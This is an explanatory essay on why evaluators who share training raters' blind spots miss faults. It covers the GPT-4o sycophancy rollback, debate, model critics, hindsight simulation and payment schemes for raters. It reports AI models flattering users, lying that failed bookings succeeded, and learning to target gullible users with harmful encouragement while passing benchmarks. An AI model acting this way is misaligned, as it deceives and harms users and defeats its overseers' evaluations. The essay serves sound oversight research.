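None of the offline evaluations that OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and explicitly discouraged the behavior in its Model Spec. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their tests were not yet part of the release process.

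The expert testers were the most independent of the training signal. They were experienced model designers who judged the model against the Model Spec, and they had no personal stake in its answers, as a user asking about a quarrel or a business plan would. However, OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, so they gave a vague warning and did not count bad replies.

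### How OpenAI weighed the results

OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' impressions justified holding back an update that had done well in evaluations and a trial. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and the trial over the testers.

For many questions, a large trial is stronger evidence than a handful of impressions. But how strongly a result indicates sycophancy depends on how much more likely it is if the model is sycophantic than if it isn't. Suppose a good trial result is 80% likely whether an update is sycophantic or simply better. The result then gives no information about sycophancy, however many people took part. Suppose also that testers would feel something was off 50% of the time with a sycophantic update and 20% of the time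 otherwise. If they report that feeling, a developer who had put the chance of sycophancy at 10% should raise it to about 22%. That may not justify cancelling a release, but it would justify spending a few days reading transcripts.

Users helped expose the problem after the release. OpenAI lists their feedback among the signals it monitored that weekend, and in its first post it thanked everyone who had spoken up. Unlike a thumbs-up, which shows only that someone was pleased, a written complaint can describe what is wrong with a reply. The full release also reached far more people than the trial, and some who complained may have been reacting to replies that other people had received. OpenAI has not said which of these factors exposed the problem.

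### How much the thumbs-up signal contributed

OpenAI has not published an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time to measure its effect. To separate the effects of user feedback, memory and fresher data, it would need to train eight versions of the update, one for each combination of the three, and measure sycophancy in all of them, because testing the changes one by one would miss any effect that appeared only in combination. The claim that the thumbs-up signal contributed is therefore based on OpenAI's own assessment. The company said that user feedback "can sometimes favor" agreeable replies and had "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

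OpenAI also did not publish figures for the trial. Users in the trial may have approved of the update for better reasons, such as more recent information, and tolerated the flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found a deliberately sycophantic model less useful than an ordinary one. Without reference labels for the replies that users rated, nobody can calculate how often they approved a bad one. Still, the incident shows that a trial in which users judged the model themselves did not prevent the release of a serious fault, which was obvious to OpenAI within days.

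### A simulation with susceptible users

Five months before the incident, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when user approval is the only reward. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and used other language models to simulate the users.

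In most of their settings, a simulated user rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model to produce more of the former and fewer of the latter, and repeated the cycle with fresh conversations. They used four kinds of conversation:

- a user with a problem such as gambling asks for support
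- a user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight
- a user wonders whether to try something harmful
- a user asks a politically loaded question

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. The model encouraged users to keep drinking or gambling, and agreed with extreme political views. It also told users that failed bookings had succeeded, because they tended to give low ratings when it admitted an error. Even sensible users would be deceived about the bookings, because they cannot see the booking tool, and new users would have the same blind spot.

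In the conversations about personal problems, the researchers then made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful encouragement could win their approval. Background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving the rest appropriate advice. The researchers report that it learned this even without being told explicitly that these users were gullible.

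A user trial would be almost useless for detecting such targeting. If harmful replies raised approval among the susceptible 2% of users from 40% to 90% and left everyone else's unchanged, overall approval would rise by one percentage point, which the developer would record as a small improvement. Outside evaluators might recognise the harm if they saw it, but a random sample of 100 conversations would contain only two with susceptible users on average, and about one such sample in eight would contain none.

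Standard tests did little better at catching the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on a toxic-language benchmark and two sycophancy benchmarks from Sharma and colleagues. Scores often did not change, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. When only 2% of users had been gameable, the scores no longer differed from the original model's. The benchmark prompts didn't contain the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour. A language model acting as judge could detect overt cases in conversations like those in training, but it was less reliable at detecting subtle steering.

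The obvious remedies also had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data to the training, up to 75% of the total, barely reduced the harm in the conversations about personal problems but improved the benchmark scores. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training often helped. It stopped the booking assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

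The study shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, made the booking tool fail every time, and had no real users. They argue that a test with real people would be expensive and ethically difficult. They also based the reward on user approval alone, whereas OpenAI combined user approval with signals for correctness and safety. They found similar results with three sizes of Gemma 2, Google's open model, so the effect is unlikely to be peculiar to one model.

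Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. With users, it can get clues about what will please a particular person from their messages and any stored memory. GPT-4o's flattery was general enough for OpenAI to notice over a weekend. OpenAI could have taken much longer to notice a model that flattered only a few susceptible users.

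### Changes to the release checks

After the withdrawal, OpenAI announced that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user trial looked good. The rule about qualitative evidence would have mattered most in April. OpenAI also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to publish the known limitations of each update.

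Two of the planned changes would collect more user opinion. OpenAI planned an optional "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would comment on a model before its release. Their comments could reveal more than thumbs-up counts, but the volunteers would still be judging replies to their own questions. OpenAI also intended to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would help when people come to regret advice they first enjoyed, but someone who never learns that the advice was bad may stay satisfied.

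OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, describes the first results. During training, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the average sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI calculated these last figures by measuring how many replies in a random sample were sycophantic. A trial can therefore supply realistic conversations without using users' approval as the measure.

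The agreement between the two measurements suggests that the test conversations were well chosen. It is weaker evidence that the scoring was sound, because OpenAI doesn't say whether the evaluation used the same grader as the training. If it did, the model may have learned to avoid what that grader recognises as sycophancy, and both measurements would miss any sycophancy the grader doesn't recognise. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, counts the immediate reduction as a large improvement but raises a similar worry that training against visible sycophancy will eventually make it subtler.

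Outside tests offer some protection against shared errors, since OpenAI is less likely to have trained its models to pass them. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, citing reporting by The Wall Street Journal, mentions two such tests. Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than the since-retired GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

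### What the 2026 system cards measure

OpenAI's later reports focus mostly on the problem's more dangerous consequences. The *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (October 2025) followed work with more than 170 mental health experts and introduced a test, graded by language models, for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

The August 2026 card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), has no section on sycophancy. For long conversations with simulated users about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, it reports the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. These tests could catch a model that validates a dangerous belief over many turns, but not one that tells each flatmate that the other should pay for the lamp, because that breaks no safety policy.

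The same card describes another conflict between a test and a trial. In the self-harm simulations, 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages broke the policy, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced in ChatGPT, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies in online trials. It released the model and said it would keep monitoring and investigate the discrepancy. Unlike in April 2025, the trials apparently measured the replies themselves rather than users' approval of them. But OpenAI built the simulations around difficult cases, which may be too rare in ordinary use for a trial to show an increase.

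OpenAI now also uses feedback to find test questions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from conversations in which users had reported a factual error. In a similar test for GPT-5.6, a language model with web access marked the errors. For Astra, OpenAI recorded whether the new model made any error and whether it repeated the one the user had reported. The user's report does not determine whether the new answer is marked correct, so a persuasive answer does not score higher for pleasing the user. The test still leaves out conversations in which the user noticed no mistake.

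## Evaluators with more information than the training raters

A user who doesn't notice a mistake can't report it. To find it, a developer needs an evaluator who knows something that the user and the training raters did not. In the score model, the appeal that fooled the training raters counts in full towards a held-out evaluator's score. An evaluator with better information is fooled less:

informed score = quality + w × shared appeal + informed evaluator's own error

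Here w is 1 for someone the appeal affects as much as it affected the training raters, and 0 for someone it doesn't affect. If an answer claims that New York is further north than Rome, checking an atlas brings w down to 0. Ten more minutes of thought without an atlas may leave w at 1, and an atlas won't help someone evaluate an answer about Roman law.

### Time and source documents

When the evidence is at hand, extra time can be enough for evaluators to avoid the raters' errors. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used the hardest questions from QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues also used. Most people who had only 45 seconds with the story got these questions wrong, while everyone who could read without a time limit got them right. The test's makers selected questions with this pattern, so the results are evidence that hurried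 readers can share errors, but they don't measure how often this happens.

More time doesn't help raters find an error if they can't see the evidence for it. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that raters who judge single sentences can't detect translation errors that only the surrounding text reveals. For example, they could miss a wrong pronoun for someone introduced in the previous sentence.

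People may fail to correct a persuasive answer they have already read, even with time and sources. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions on surgery, two areas of law and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, the freelancers read an answer and argument from GPT-4, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong.

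Freelancers with no further help ended up 74% accurate, while GPT-4 was 75% accurate. The other freelancers, who also received questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research, were 73% accurate. Experts thought only about 40% of these questions were likely to be useful.

Another ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers and averaged 73%. They may have been much better evaluators than this similar accuracy suggests. Someone who accepts every answer from a model that is right 75% of the time is also right 75% of the time, but approves all of its wrong answers. Someone who independently picks the right option 73% of the time, whether or not the model is right, approves only 27% of its wrong answers. The ten people's real figure was probably higher, because questions a model gets wrong are often hard for people too. Their scores also varied widely, from 50% to 90%. Still,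 evaluators who research a question before seeing the model's answer don't start with the model's mistake in mind.

### Professional translators and crowdworkers

The best-documented comparison of experts with crowdworkers predates ChatGPT. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, re-rated translations from WMT 2020, an annual contest for translation systems. For each of two language pairs, they took ten sets of translations, including two or three by people, and had three groups rate them:

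- crowdworkers scored each segment, usually a sentence, from 0 to 6
- six professional translators used the same scale
- six other professionals marked up to five errors in each segment and how serious they were

A minor error added one penalty point and a major error added five, so a segment with one major and two minor errors scored 7. Most minor punctuation errors added only 0.1, and a segment too garbled to analyse scored 25. The table shows five of the ten sets of translations from Chinese to English, with each set's rank among the ten in brackets.

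| Translation | Crowdworkers' score | Professionals' score | Professionals' error points (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) | 3.43 (1st) |
| Human B | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) | 3.62 (2nd) |
| VolcTrans | 5.04 (5th) | 4.03 (3rd) | 5.03 (3rd) |
| THUNLP | 5.11 (1st) | 3.98 (7th) | 5.34 (7th) |
| Online-B | 4.83 (10th) | 3.89 (10th) | 5.85 (10th) |

The crowdworkers agreed with the professionals about the worst system but preferred THUNLP's machine translations to both human ones. Both groups used the same scale and could see the Chinese text, so their rankings differed mainly because of who the raters were. Three professionals but only one crowdworker rated each segment, so the crowd's averages were also noisier. The professionals who only gave scores produced nearly the same ranking as those who marked errors. Expertise therefore changed the ranking more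 than error marking did, although marking errors separated human from machine translations more clearly.

A linguist paraphrased one set of English-to-German translations to move it as far as possible from the usual wording. Crowdworkers ranked this set fifth, below two machine systems, while both groups of professionals ranked it above every machine system. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. If so, a system trained on crowdworkers' ratings would learn to translate literally, and other crowdworkers evaluating it would rate its translations highly.

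The contest's own ratings agreed less with the professionals' error marks. For Chinese to English, crowdworkers compared each translation with a human reference translation instead of the Chinese original, and they ranked Human B last of the nine sets they rated. But for English to German, the contest's raters were researchers and translators who worked from the English original, and they ranked the paraphrased translation last. Those ratings covered less than half the segments, and different documents for different systems, so expertise may not make up for sparse or uneven sampling.

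Freitag and colleagues treat the professionals' error marks as the standard, so their study can't reveal mistakes that the professionals share. For instance, translators might undervalue good wording that their training discourages. The professionals also differed in severity, with the strictest recording 26% more error points than average on the Chinese texts and the most lenient 29% fewer.

Expert evaluation is expensive too. Freitag and colleagues estimate that a reliable ranking takes about 951 professional ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. They count a ranking as reliable if its expected rank correlation with the full results is at least 0.9, which for ten systems allows about two of the 45 pairs to be in the wrong order.

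### Experts judging answers

Experts and crowdworkers also disagree about emotional support. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) measured their agreement using weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.1 to 0.63, with a median of 0.33, and crowdworkers systematically rated empathy higher than experts did. The study suggests that crowdworkers gave speakers credit for good intentions, while experts applied formal frameworks for empathic communication.

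Those frameworks may cause the experts to make their own errors. If a message followed the textbook but annoyed its recipient, experts with the same training might all overrate it. Comparing their ratings with crowdworkers' ratings would not expose this error, but asking recipients whether the message had helped them might.

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) offers some evidence that a model judge can influence experts' ratings, and the same judge could influence many experts at once. Experts who had rated long-form answers reviewed their sharpest disagreements with a model judge, often after seeing its reasoning. They could keep their own rating, switch to the model's or call the difference subjective. Experts from a closely related field switched more often than specialists in the topic.

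Switching is sensible when the model explains a detail the expert didn't know. But if the explanation is wrong, several near-experts who read it may make the same mistake. The review covered only the ten questions with the most disagreement at each level of expertise, and the study doesn't establish how many switches were errors.

### Two debaters or one adviser

An evaluator who lacks the source or the expertise can get help from someone who has them, but the helper may be wrong or dishonest. In a debate, two helpers argue for opposite answers. Michael and colleagues tested this with 19 people, mostly members of New York University's debate team, who served as debaters and judges. The debaters could read the story behind a QuALITY question and quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The judge saw only their arguments and quotations. For comparison, in other sessions a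 single adviser argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half.

Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single adviser. A one-sided argument can leave out evidence, as the genuine but misleading quotations about the Belphins did, and an opposing debater can supply it. In the single-adviser sessions, 52% of the judges' mistakes came from advisers obscuring the relevant evidence. In 46% of the mistakes after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, so better debaters should make judges more accurate.

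When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% with one adviser, which is no real difference. Michael and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-4 was not yet skilled enough at arguing or deceiving.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested language models of different strengths. According to Recchia and colleagues, judges were less accurate with a stronger adviser because they agreed with it more often, and it was wrong half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that more persuasive debaters, by contrast, made judges more accurate.

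### Newer tests with human judges

These early experiments gave debaters a text that the judge could not read. Carro and colleagues instead relied on a difference in knowledge. Claude Opus 4.5 debated or gave advice about little-known developments in science and technology, and 507 people served as judges across five experiments. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had earlier used claims about COVID-19.

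| Experiment | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims (2025) | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Science and technology (2026) | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Judges in the 2026 study's debate condition showed a statistically significant improvement, but they started below the 50% expected from guessing. Afterwards, apparently 53 of 92 (58%) were right, with a margin of error of ten points. They ended nine points more accurate than people with a single adviser, but that difference has a margin of error of about 15 points. The COVID-19 study found a similar advantage of ten points, which was very unlikely to be due to chance.

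Accuracy improved further when Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of several judges by vote. It rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% with a weighted vote. Having the judges discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Like averaging, though, voting can't remove a mistake that most of the judges share.

An adviser who is wrong half the time is also easier to outperform than a real assistant. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5, which had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly. Their answers were 71% accurate, compared with the 75% they would have scored by accepting the model's original answers. People who first read the model's arguments for both options did no better overall, but they were more accurate on questions the model had got wrong.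 The researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, but it measures the ability a developer needs in an evaluator. They knew of no published test in which human judges using such a method had outperformed people who simply consulted a modern model arguing for its own preferred answer.

### Model-written critiques

A simpler way to help evaluators is to give them a list of faults. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models at OpenAI to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. That figure measures human preference, so it may partly reflect how convincing the critiques were.

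The errors the critics found are better evidence. The critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and they found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless. An evaluator with a critic could have seen these errors. The critics also invented bugs, which might mislead a reviewer into rejecting good code. Teams of a contractor and a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer.

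### When the assistant brings its own errors

If a developer gives the same critic to training raters and held-out evaluators, both groups may assume that code is sound when the critic flags no bugs. They may then miss the same bugs, whereas without the critic they might have made different mistakes. McAleese and colleagues trained their critics with RLHF, so the critics could also learn to raise objections that persuade people but are wrong. Debate has a similar weakness when both debaters are copies of one model, as in the experiments by Carro and colleagues, because neither copy is likely to correct a factual error they share.

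Model judges can have the same weaknesses as a hurried human reader. In *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025), two model judges rated fluent but partly wrong answers more leniently than human experts did. GPT-4.1-mini disagreed strongly with the experts on about 11% of its ratings and Claude Sonnet 4 on about 5%. Model judges can also have biases that people lack, such as the preference for length and vagueness that Bharadwaj and colleagues found.

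Debate is also less dependable with a model as judge. In the tests by Carro and colleagues, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that decline could be chance. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to discuss a question until they agreed, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. (The researchers had instructed some of the copies to hold false beliefs, which explains the low starting point.)

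A developer can test an assistant by having people judge outputs that have reference labels, some with its help and some without. The developer should look separately at the wrong outputs that the assistant failed to flag. If people approve more of these with the assistant than without it, the assistant is adding a shared error, even if it reduces mistakes overall.

### Ratings after the consequences

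Some information becomes available only after the user has acted on the advice. A customer who buys a television soon learns whether it has the features that the shop's chatbot promised. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, use this in a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Their main example is a shop chatbot, and training it works as follows:

1. A simulated customer who needs a particular feature, such as an 8K screen, asks the chatbot about three televisions. The chatbot has their specifications, but the customer does not.
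2. The customer buys one of them or leaves.
3. A language model simulates the outcome, for example that the television turns out not to have an 8K screen.
4. The simulated customer compares the service with that of another shop, taking the outcomes into account.
5. The researchers train the chatbot on many such comparisons.

For ordinary RLHF, the researchers left out step 3, so the customer gave feedback right after the conversation. A chatbot can then get a better rating by raising the customer's hopes. In RLHS, the simulated outcome depends on which television the customer bought but not on what the chatbot said about it, so a false promise no longer improves the rating.

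Llama 3.1 70B played the customer and simulated the outcomes. To check the model against human judgment, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios. The model preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time.

The researchers also measured how well each purchase served the customer, which they call true utility. Suppose two of the televisions have 8K screens and cost $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the cheaper one scores 1, and buying the more expensive one scores 0.77 (1,438 / 1,860). Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a television without an 8K screen scores −1. In one set of simulations, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback earned an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' true utility was −0.71. When the chatbot was trained on feedback given with hindsight, its rating fell to 0.41, but true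 utility rose to 0.18.

Then 200 people each used one of two trained chatbots for an imaginary purchase. They rated the chatbot once after deciding what to do, and again after those who bought a product had learned whether it met their requirements.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
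| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before learning the outcome, people rated the two chatbots about equally, although one often led customers to buy the wrong product. The same people rated them again afterwards, so the change in ratings comes from the added information rather than a change of evaluators. The setting favoured hindsight because one fact settled whether the purchase was a mistake. Participants also chose from fixed questions, read pre-generated replies and typically finished in about five minutes.

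### If the simulated consequences are wrong

Random mistakes in the simulation weaken the training signal without reversing it. Suppose the simulator reports the wrong outcome 20% of the time, whatever the customer bought. Good purchases then appear successful 80% of the time and bad ones 20%, so the gap between them shrinks from 100 percentage points to 60. With an error rate of e, the gap is 1 − 2e, so good purchases still appear successful more often than bad ones as long as e is below one half.

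Liang and colleagues tested a less accurate simulator by using the small model they were training, Llama 2 7B, to predict the outcomes. True utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

Mistakes that consistently lean one way are more dangerous than random ones. Suppose a health chatbot recommends remedies, and the simulator always predicts that a useless herb will cure a headache. Training then rewards the chatbot for recommending the herb, and held-out evaluators who see the same simulation will approve, so the simulator's error becomes part of the shared appeal. Liang and colleagues argue that a chatbot has no incentive to distort outcomes that are independent of what it says. This is true of the predicted outcome of any given choice, but the chatbot influences which choice the user makes, so it can learn to recommend whatever the simulator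 overrates. The test with the smaller simulator doesn't show how serious this problem is, because that model's mistakes may have been mostly random.

The theory behind RLHS deals with a different fault, stopping the simulation too early. Suppose each step's benefit lies between 0 and 1 and counts for 90% as much as the one before, so the total can't exceed 10. Ignoring everything after 50 further steps can change the comparison between two chatbots by at most 0.05, but stopping after ten can change it by up to 3.1. A simulation that covers only the first week of a loan could therefore miss most of the harm.

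Evaluators who see real outcomes, such as product returns or a later diagnosis, don't depend on the simulator. A developer can also compare a sample of simulated outcomes with real ones and check whether the simulator's errors make the model's recommendations look better than they are.

### Two ways to spend 100 hours

Suppose a developer can pay for 100 hours of evaluation. Raters like the training raters take three minutes per answer, so she can buy 2,000 of their ratings. Evaluators who check each answer against its sources take 30 minutes at the same hourly pay, so she can buy only 200. Either way, half the ratings are for answers from before training and half are for answers from after it.

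In the earlier example with a trade-off between appeal and quality, selection raised appeal by 3.1 points and lowered quality by 0.6. For the next table, we assume that access to sources changes only w, the share of the appeal that still affects evaluators, and leaves the variance of their own errors at 2.

| Evaluation | w | Reported change | Margin of error | Real change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
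| 2,000 ratings without sources | 1 | +2.5 | ±0.2 | −0.6 |
| 200 ratings with sources | 0.5 | +0.9 | ±0.4 | −0.6 |
| 200 ratings with sources | 0.1 | −0.3 | ±0.5 | −0.6 |
| 200 ratings with sources | 0 | −0.6 | ±0.5 | −0.6 |

The larger group's ratings give a precise estimate of an improvement that didn't happen. Evaluators with sources are closer to the truth in every row, but they report a decline only if access to the sources removes more than 80% of the appeal. Even at 90%, 200 ratings are too few to distinguish the decline from no change, though they are enough to rule out a gain of 2.5 points.

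If there is no shared appeal, the larger group is the better choice. Both groups then report the true gain of 2.5 points on average, with a margin of error of 0.2 for the larger group's 2,000 ratings and 0.6 for the smaller group's 200. If the true gain were only 0.4 points, the smaller group would probably fail to detect it.

A developer who doesn't know which situation she is in can split her hours between the two methods. Ninety hours of quick rating give her 1,800 ratings, and ten hours of checking against sources give her 20. If w is 0.1, the quick raters report a gain of 2.5 points, give or take 0.2, and the evaluators with sources report a loss of 0.3, give or take 1.5. Twenty ratings are far too few to measure the change in quality, but they are enough to show that the quick raters' figure is too high.

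## Evaluators with different incentives

An evaluator who earns a flat 50 cents per answer may not use an atlas even if she has one, because every minute she spends looking things up lowers her hourly pay. The training raters had the same reason to hurry if the developer paid them the same way. Pay is then one of the shared working conditions that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue can affect what raters notice and tolerate. Paying held-out evaluators differently might make their mistakes less like those of the training raters.

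A bonus can motivate an evaluator to read a source or voice a doubt that others don't seem to share, but it can't help her judge an answer that depends on a fact she has no way of finding out. Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators more for correct verdicts, and training the model still made them more likely to approve its wrong answers.

### Payment for agreement

Without reference labels, a developer can't pay evaluators for correct verdicts. The simplest substitute is to pay a bonus when two evaluators give the same verdict. Von Ahn and Dabbish used this idea in a 2004 computer game, where two players saw the same picture and scored if they typed the same label. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 schemes for rewarding reports that nobody can check, and uses a picture of a lynx to show that rewarding agreement can discourage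 precise answers. A player who recognises the animal as an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because her partner probably doesn't know the species.

When most people share a misconception, the bonus pays those who know better to repeat it. Suppose 70% of evaluators think New York is further north. An evaluator who knows the answer will match a randomly chosen colleague 30% of the time if she answers correctly and 70% of the time if she answers incorrectly.

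The bonus also rewards shortcuts. Two careful evaluators who are each right on 80% of yes/no items agree on only 68% of them if their errors are independent, as in the earlier example. Two evaluators who approve every long answer and reject every short one always agree. The table shows an evaluator's net earnings per item if each match pays 1 and careful work takes time and effort worth 0.03. It assumes that half the answers are long, half are correct, and length is unrelated to correctness.

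| | Partner works carefully | Partner goes by length |
|---|---|---|
| She works carefully | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| She goes by length | 0.50 | 1.00 |

An evaluator should work carefully if her partner does. But both earn more if they both judge by length, and once they do, neither gains by switching back to careful work.

People can also agree on a wrong answer without a bonus for agreeing. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) describes a test in which 80 people read the text of a model's reasoning and answered 50 questions about how it had reasoned. On 25 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time. Paying people to agree would have rewarded the wrong answer on most of those 25 questions.

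### Peer prediction

Peer prediction schemes compare each person's report with other people's and set rewards meant to encourage honesty. In the original version, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published in 2005, the organiser converts each rater's verdict into a forecast of what another rater will say, and pays the first rater according to the forecast's accuracy. A rater who thinks an answer is good has reason to expect that others will too, so her honest verdict produces the best forecast if the others are honest. The organiser must know in advance how common good answers are and how raters' verdicts depend on quality.

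Later versions don't need this knowledge. One pays raters for matching but subtracts the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater says yes. Two raters who approve everything always match, but they would also always match by chance, so they earn nothing. Two careful raters in the earlier example earn 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 per item, before accounting for their effort. Two raters who judge by length still earn more, at 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50 per item.

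Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that this weakness is general. Their main example is students grading one another's essays, who can see length, formatting and grammatical mistakes at a glance. Suppose a payment formula uses only the grades, and the students' judgments of length follow the same statistical pattern as their judgments of quality. The students then earn the same for either, and judging length takes less work. So for any such formula that works without advance knowledge of the pattern, there are situations in which all the students would be better off ignoring quality.

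The proof doesn't show that raters will do this. Evaluators who work separately can't agree on a plan, though length may be such an obvious thing to coordinate on that they don't need one. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment on Mechanical Turk in which participants played a simple peer-prediction game over many rounds and could see what each outcome would pay. They soon coordinated on dishonest reports that paid more than honest ones, while a control group with flat pay reported more truthfully. The game favoured flat pay because honesty took no effort, and repeated play made coordination easy. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown cite other experiments in which people reported truthfully under such schemes, so the evidence is mixed.

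### Spot checks against reference labels

A developer who can afford a few reference labels can pay evaluators directly for correct verdicts. She checks a random share of each evaluator's verdicts against the labels, pays for those that match, and pays a fixed amount, possibly nothing, for each unchecked verdict. Evaluators must not know which items she will check.

Suppose that a right verdict on a checked item earns 1, careful work again costs 0.03 per item, and it raises accuracy from 50% to 80%. If the developer checks a share p of the items, careful work pays for itself when

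p × (0.80 − 0.50) > 0.03

so the break-even point is 10%. At 5%, a careful evaluator earns 0.01 per item after the cost of her effort and a careless one earns 0.025. At 20%, the careful one earns 0.13 and the careless one 0.10. Any fixed payment for unchecked items goes to both and leaves the break-even point unchanged.

If length predicted the right verdict 70% of the time, careful work would be only ten points more accurate than judging by length, and the developer would have to check 30% of items to make care worthwhile for the evaluator. She could check fewer by paying more for each right verdict. No rate of checking makes care worthwhile if it doesn't improve accuracy, as when the evaluator holds a false belief and can't look up the answer.

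It might seem sensible to pay for agreement on the unchecked items as well. In this example, doing so would raise the necessary rate of checking from 10% to 56%, because the checks would first have to outweigh what evaluators earn by going by length together:

0.80p + 0.68(1 − p) − 0.03 > 0.50p + 1.00(1 − p)

Even then, an evaluator whose colleagues all rated by length would lose money by being the first to work carefully, unless the developer checked more than 66% of items. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove a similar result for every peer-prediction scheme they knew of that doesn't require advance knowledge of raters' judgments. Adding such a scheme to spot checks never reduces the checking needed to make honest work the best outcome for everyone, and may increase it. Spot checks alone also make careful work the best choice whatever other evaluators do. Two of the three researchers had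 helped run a spot-checking system for peer grading in a large class over three years, and report that it worked well.

The proof allows for random mistakes in the reference labels. If the labels are right 90% of the time, independently of the evaluators' errors, careful verdicts match them 74% of the time and guesses match them 50% of the time. The break-even rate therefore rises from 10% to only 12.5%. Labels that share the raters' misconception are worse, because an evaluator then loses money whenever she catches the error.

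*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes checks by experts as the industry's usual quality control for preference data, but warns that they can require too many samples. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) instead used a reward model to choose the checks. Annotators on Prolific compared nine pairs of replies for safety. Two of the pairs were "golden questions", for which the reward model gave one reply a probability of more than 99.99% of being preferred. The correct answer was the reply that people had already preferred in the dataset. Such questions can catch someone who clicks at random, but they also penalise an evaluator who spots a fault that earlier raters and the reward model missed. Careless evaluators might also recognise the questions because they are so easy.

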